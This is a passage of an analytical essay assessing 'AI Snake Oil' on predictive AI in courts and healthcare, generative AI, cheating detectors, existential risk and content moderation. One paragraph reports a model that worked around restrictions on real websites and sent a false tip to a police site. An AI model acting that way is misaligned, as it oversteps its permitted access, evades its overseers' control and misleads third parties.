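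Dressel and Farid also found that untrained people recruited online did about as well as COMPAS. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result, but in three other datasets people did worse than the software, especially when they got no feedback on earlier guesses. In one of those datasets, participants had fuller case descriptions and no feedback, as a judge might. The half of the offenders they rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who later returned to prison, compared with 74 percent for an established scoring tool and 80 percent for the researchers' own regression. These results support statistical scoring in courts, but not the use of a secret formula with 137 inputs.

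Other flaws would remain even if COMPAS were more accurate. It asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and the favourable answer is obvious. Errors in criminal records have produced wrong scores, and defendants cannot correct the information the tool uses about them, which Wang and colleagues call a lack of contestability. The tool also predicts arrests rather than crimes, and heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there for the same behaviour.

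A correct forecast may not lead to a good decision. Suppose COMPAS correctly identifies someone who is likely to miss a court date. The court could jail that person, but Wang and colleagues cite research in which simple reminders reduced missed appearances. They also cite evidence that higher bail can make re-offending more likely, so a court that raises bail because of a high risk score may help cause the re-offending that the score predicted.

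### Race and the conflict between fairness measures

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The tool's defenders answered that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true, because when re-arrest rates differ between groups, a score that means the same chance of re-arrest for each group will generally produce different rates of wrong high-risk ratings.

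Suppose police later re-arrest 550 of 1,000 defendants in group A and 410 of 1,000 in group B. These are roughly the rates for African American and other defendants in the COMPAS data, based on the counts in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*. If a tool flags 550 people in A and 410 in B, and 60 percent of the flags in each group are correct, it makes 330 correct flags in A and 246 in B. It therefore also flags 60 percent of the people re-arrested in each group.

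By those two measures the tool treats the groups identically. But it has wrongly flagged 220 of the 450 people in A who stayed out of trouble, or 49 percent, and 164 of the 590 in B, or 28 percent. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the general relationship like this:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × s

Here p is the share of the group that police re-arrest, v is the share of flagged people whom police re-arrest, and s is the share of re-arrested people whom the tool had flagged. If v and s are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg and colleagues reached a closely related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

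Collins objects that the book reports ProPublica's finding without explaining this. The objection is fair, especially since Narayanan and Kapoor had explained the point in the 2023 study. In that study, Wang and colleagues conclude from the mathematics that no adjustment to the software can remove the unfairness, because its causes lie outside the software. Collins, by contrast, thinks a simple, open rule at least lets the public choose which trade-off it prefers and apply that choice consistently. The formula holds for any yes-or-no decision, including a judge's, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer the judge to software.

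The Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, can overstate risk in places where violent re-offending is rare. It draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 US jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, violent re-offending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. A score that meant a 10 percent risk in the original data might mean a risk below 1 percent locally. Wang and colleagues report that this mismatch leads courts to detain too many people. It looks easier to fix than most of the flaws, since a county could keep the tool's ranking of defendants and use its own records to estimate the risk at each score. However, counties where violent re-offending is rare may have too few cases to do this.

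### Healthcare

Private insurers run many of the plans in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and some use AI to predict how long a patient will need care. In one case Narayanan and Kapoor describe, the software predicted that an 85-year-old woman would be ready to leave after 17 days. On that day she was in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help, but her insurer stopped paying for her care.

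The average accuracy of such forecasts hardly matters if an insurer treats them as cut-off dates. Even if the software perfectly predicted the median stay for similar patients, which would be useful for planning beds, half of them would stay longer and the insurer would stop paying for them too early.

In November 2023 families sued UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, over a tool called nH Predict. Their complaint alleges that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. UnitedHealth says the tool does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. People with strong cases are the most likely to appeal, so the 90 percent figure isn't an error rate for all denials. But if the 0.2 percent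 figure is accurate, a formal right of appeal protects very few people.

Optum's ImpactPro picks out patients for extra care. In the version that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in *Science* in 2019, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk entered the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. The software predicted healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need. Black patients had cost less on average than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the software rated their need as lower. Wang and colleagues call this a target-construct mismatch, in which the model predicts one thing while the decision-maker cares about another.

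In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, Inzlicht replies that researchers found the bias, changed the formula and effectively eliminated it, which nobody can do with a biased doctor. Obermeyer's team did report that predicting a mix of health and cost cut the bias by 84 percent. Choosing a new target is a design change, so this result counts against the claim by Wang and colleagues that a design change cannot easily fix such flaws.

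The repair was possible because hospital records contained a better measure of need: the number of chronic illnesses each patient had. Courts have no comparable measure, since crimes that police never discover go unrecorded. The repair also depended on outsiders having access to both the scores and the patients' records. Researchers have comparable public data on COMPAS from one Florida county, but HireVue restricts how even its audit can be used. Some proxies are therefore easier to fix than others. Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from the cases that suit them, as do the book's critics.

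Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, released a tool in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool, and in 2021 independent researchers measured its AUC at 0.63. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. This is a form of data leakage, because a doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection.

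Wang and colleagues cite Epic's sepsis tool as evidence of the limits to prediction, but sepsis is a biological process, and the case is better evidence of poor testing. Epic withdrew the one-size-fits-all version and in 2022 introduced a replacement that hospitals train on their own patients' data. This addresses differences between hospitals, but each hospital still has to check that its version works.

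The people behind Allegheny County's child welfare tool described its accuracy as comparable to a mammogram's, but later found that data leakage had inflated their estimates.

### Who has to prove that a tool works?

Outsiders exposed the problems at Optum and Epic only after the products were in wide use. Wang and colleagues would instead treat any tool of this kind as illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the seven flaws, and they offer 27 questions for the developer to answer. The standard would be higher when the stakes are higher and when people have less freedom to go elsewhere. A court that detains people would therefore have to prove much more than a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday.

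Someone still has to make the decision while the developer gathers evidence, and Inzlicht would say that the existing method deserves the same scrutiny as the new tool. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, since they say a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. One alternative they favour is sorting people into broad categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities put older people and health workers near the front of the queue instead of calculating a risk score for each person. People could understand the order, argue about it and plan around it. A reasonable burden of proof would require a developer to show that its tool beats both current practice and a simple public rule like this.

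American law in late 2026 doesn't generally require evidence that predictive tools work. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, with fines of up to $1,500 a day per violation, but the state comptroller found fault with its enforcement in a December 2025 audit. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026. Both rules concern discrimination, so an employer could comply with them while using software that predicts nothing.

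The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor want. Since February 2025 it has banned using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, and it has largely banned software that infers emotions at work. It also requires developers of tools for hiring, credit and much of criminal justice to test and document the tools' accuracy before selling them, although most developers may certify their own compliance. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

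## What does the book say about generative AI and content moderation, and has it held up?

Narayanan and Kapoor view generative AI much more favorably than software that scores defendants and job applicants. They call its progress "genuine and remarkable" and use chatbots in their own research, for tasks from formatting citations to understanding a jargon-filled paper in an unfamiliar field. But they described the products of 2024 as "immature, unreliable, and prone to misuse". Their judgment of the technology has held up differently from their judgment of the products.

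### Invented facts and unpaid material

The model behind a chatbot learns statistical patterns from a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the model to give the actual next word a higher probability. To answer a question, the model calculates probabilities for the next word, picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It does this without looking anything up. Common facts usually come out right because many documents repeat them, but when a fact is obscure, the model may produce something that only sounds right.

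The book's best-known example is Google's promotional video for its chatbot Bard, in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first photograph of a planet orbiting another star. An astrophysicist spotted the mistake, and Google's market value fell by about $100 billion. The Science News reviewer got a similar error after asking Google about oceans in the solar system that aren't made of water. Google's AI summary suggested Enceladus, a moon of Saturn famous for its saltwater ocean.

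According to a Publishers Weekly review, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can stop chatbots from giving out false information. In their own introduction, they are milder and mention promising ideas for making it less likely. Both can be true, since errors can become rare without disappearing, but only the milder position helps in judging whether a product is worth using.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the arrival of chatbots to giving everyone in the world a free buzzsaw. They think misuse is common partly because using a chatbot well takes effort, unlike using it badly. For example, someone selling AI-generated books on Amazon may not care about accuracy, even in a guide to which wild mushrooms are safe to eat.

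They also object that generative AI uses creative work without paying for it. During the 2023 Hollywood strikes, actors feared that studios would train software on old footage and generate new performances from it without paying them. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about search engines. Even if AI answers were always correct, they would repackage what other websites had published without sending those sites any readers or revenue.

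Narayanan and Kapoor hoped that law and technology together would solve most of these problems. One early lawsuit gave writers part of what they wanted. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, could lawfully train its models on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. The settlement doesn't help an author whose book a developer bought and scanned.

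### Software that claims to detect AI-written essays

Narayanan's complaint that cheating detectors flag the wrong students fits the early tools well. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July. In the company's own tests, it caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. At those rates, if a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector would flag 26 of them and 81 of the 900 honest essays, so about three in four accusations would be false.

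*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61 percent of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words.

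Some newer detectors are much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that one commercial product, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse on medium and long passages, while an open-source detector did far worse. The claim that this kind of software doesn't work is therefore out of date, and "cannot work" was always hard to defend, because a detector doesn't have to predict the future. The result may not hold for later chatbots, though, and wrongly accused students still can't easily prove their innocence. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather change teaching and exams. They encourage their own students to use AI, and admit that this is easier at a university as rich as Princeton.

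### The 2024 verdict in late 2026

The preface to the 2025 paperback changed the book's emphasis more than its verdict. Narayanan and Kapoor remained "cautiously optimistic" about chatbots. They wrote that AI could produce entire applications, "albeit simple ones", and that they could hardly imagine going back to programming without it. But they thought the pitfalls were getting harder to avoid as the products became more capable. Their example was subtle bugs in AI-written code. A bug that makes an answer slightly wrong is harder to catch than one that crashes the program immediately.

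They also warned that learning to use these tools productively takes time. A trial by Becker and colleagues that year supports the warning. Experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is better evidence of how badly people judge their own productivity than of what AI can do now.

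"Simple" and "immature" are both out of date. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, with two other leading models at about 21 percent. "Unreliable" has held up better, because the best system still falls short of the professional on most projects.

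Reliability also depends on how easily people can check the work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean's checker rejects invalid steps, so even a model that makes things up can produce a proof people can trust. Nobody has a comparable checker for a freelance design project or a summary of medical research.

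Narayanan and Kapoor's early outline of the book, in AI as Normal Technology, helps explain why AI did so well at mathematics. They attribute AI's success at the board game Go to clear rules and to the unlimited data a program can create by playing against itself. Formal proofs also have clear rules, and a computer can check as many attempts as a model makes.

The outdated parts of the book are mostly its descriptions of products. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor expected the technology to keep advancing, video generators and automated scripts to revive the disputes in Hollywood, and society to have a painful time adjusting. Kapoor said in a Princeton interview that generative AI had been improving "year over year" at a very impressive rate.

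### Existential risk, and people against machines

The chapter on existential risk asks whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. People who fear this often treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, as a threshold after which everything changes. Narayanan and Kapoor instead describe a "ladder of generality", as Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* explains. The earliest computing devices did one job, such as tabulating a census. General-purpose computers then saved people from building a new machine for each task, machine learning saved them from writing a new program, and language models let them describe the task in English. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't know how many rungs were left, but in 2024 they thought "we're not very high up on the ladder yet". They expected later rungs to require long periods of learning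 from people and the physical world, as self-driving cars had. The Riemann proof suggests that AI can advance far in some fields without such learning.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose defending against specific threats. Better laboratory security and controls on the materials for engineering viruses, for example, would protect people from a pandemic whether or not anyone had used AI to start it. The pair developed this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. Its main answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

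Collins thinks the book's arguments against existential risk are weaker than its critique of business, but notes that Narayanan and Kapoor have developed them a lot since. One weak point is the claim that AI acting alone will be no more capable than people with AI's help. This assumes that the AI helping people will do so reliably. If several companies train their models in similar ways, the defenders' AI could have the same fault as the AI that has gone wrong.

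The legal scholar Paul Ohm, writing in Jotwell in June 2026, finds the "normal technology" view persuasive overall but thinks it relies too much on resilience. He would pay more attention to the few companies and investors who profit from AI and have the power to shape it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their position. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is right "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example if AI starts improving itself in a rapid cycle. In 2024 he and Kapoor stressed that programmers have used software to build better software for decades, and that research on aligning a hypothetical superintelligence was "inherently limited". *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) now counts alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, as one part of a wider set of defences,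 but still describes resilience as the most neglected part.

According to the publisher's summary of the 2025 edition, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should be "far more worried" about what others do with AI than about what it does on its own. Cyberattacks in autumn 2026 support their view. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

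That last finding also supports the authors' policy, because a company can patch its systems without knowing whether a person or a program will attack them. It fits less well with their view, quoted in Understanding AI, that AI for finding software flaws has on balance improved security because defenders have the same tools. Even with those tools, a small hospital may not fix its flaws as quickly as a criminal can now find them.

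Evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, which reported in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The company took two months to detect and report it.

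The attackers have done more damage so far than software acting against its developers' instructions. But the false tip did little harm mainly because the police site marked it as spam, and a more capable model with access to something important might do more. The incidents also show that software can act against its developers' instructions without being superintelligent or wanting power. The book's ranking of the two dangers is reasonable for 2026, but this evidence can't show that the ranking will last.

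### Seven problems with automated moderation

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Congress that AI would deal with hate speech, fake news and terrorist content on the platform. The content moderation chapter gives seven reasons why better AI won't be enough.

Moderation software misses context and handles some languages and cultures badly. Facebook itself had the same weakness in Myanmar, where it relied on a single moderator proficient in Burmese, according to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book. Models learn from past decisions, so they make mistakes on new kinds of posts. Users also evade them on purpose, as when communities that discuss eating disorders invent slang. Some mistakes can be fatal, such as overlooking a user in imminent danger of self-harm.

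Regulation can make matters worse by rewarding platforms for removing too much. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American copyright law, which has made YouTube more responsive to copyright holders than to ordinary users whose lawful videos its software takes down. The final reason is that people disagree about what platforms should allow.

Several of these problems combined in the case of a San Francisco father. His toddler had a swollen penis, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment. His phone automatically copied them to Google, and software flagged them as child sexual abuse. Google closed his account and reported him to the police. "AI as Normal Technology" reports that he lost more than a decade of contacts, emails and photos.

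The software may have been right about what the photographs contained. They were innocent because a nurse had requested them, but that request wasn't in the photographs. Software could take such requests into account only if Google let it read people's medical messages, which would reduce their privacy. The failure wasn't the software's alone. The New York Times, which broke the story in 2022, reported that a human moderator would have reviewed the photographs after the software flagged them. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. That supports Narayanan's demand for human appeals, as long as the person hearing the appeal can consider outside evidence and overturn the decision.

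### Where the line belongs

Narayanan and Kapoor think the deepest problem in content moderation is disagreement over the rules. Facebook once took down "Napalm Girl", a photograph of a naked, burned child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Its policy staff had discussed the photograph, decided that it couldn't stay, and put it in the training materials for moderators, so even a flawless filter would have removed it. Many people, including Narayanan, had wrongly assumed that a crude nudity filter failed to recognise a famous picture. In an early outline in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that "AI can't make policy, only implement it."

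Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for AI in content moderation, and expect it to take over much of the unpleasant work that tens of thousands of moderators now do, many of them in poor countries. Kapoor is optimistic about software that spots nudity or a particular hate symbol. Both want people to write the rules, hear appeals and keep looking at posts, because someone has to notice when a new kind of speech doesn't fit the existing policy.

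Language models that can apply a written policy weaken some of the seven objections. Older filters learned what broke the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules meant labelling new ones. In *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), OpenAI described a method in which experts write a policy and label a few examples. The model then uses the policy to label the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt the model to explain its labels, clarify the policy and repeat the process. OpenAI said this could cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours. GPT-4 labelled posts about as well as lightly trained moderators but less well than experienced ones.

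This helps most with new cases, because an editor can add a paragraph about a new slang term the day someone notices it. It helps less with culture, because although using a model that reads Burmese is better than relying on one Burmese speaker, the model may still miss what a phrase means in a particular town that month. It doesn't help at all when the deciding fact isn't in the post, as with the father in San Francisco.

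Moderation decisions also depend on the choice of model. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven moderation systems, most of them built on language models, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems often disagreed about whether the same sentence was hate speech, and they disagreed more about some groups than others. A platform that switches suppliers could therefore change what it treats as hate speech without anyone deciding to. When OpenAI released models in October 2025 that apply whatever policy a developer gives them, it conceded that a filter trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could still do better on complex risks.

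A language model can also draft a policy, so "can't make policy" is too strong if it refers to ability. The argument works better as a claim about authority. A chatbot can write a sensible rule on nudity in war photographs, but the fact that software wrote it gives people who want a different rule no reason to accept it. Narayanan makes the same point about a mayoral candidate who promised to let a chatbot run the city. He argues that politics is hard because it is where people settle their deepest differences.

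In January 2025, Meta, Facebook's parent company, estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes. It stopped scanning automatically for every kind of violation and focused on serious ones such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, it would generally wait for a user to complain. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Most of the fall in mistakes probably came from using the software less, since Meta changed its rules and thresholds at the same time. A more accurate filter would ease the tradeoff between wrongful removals and bullying, but someone would still have to decide how much of each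 to accept.
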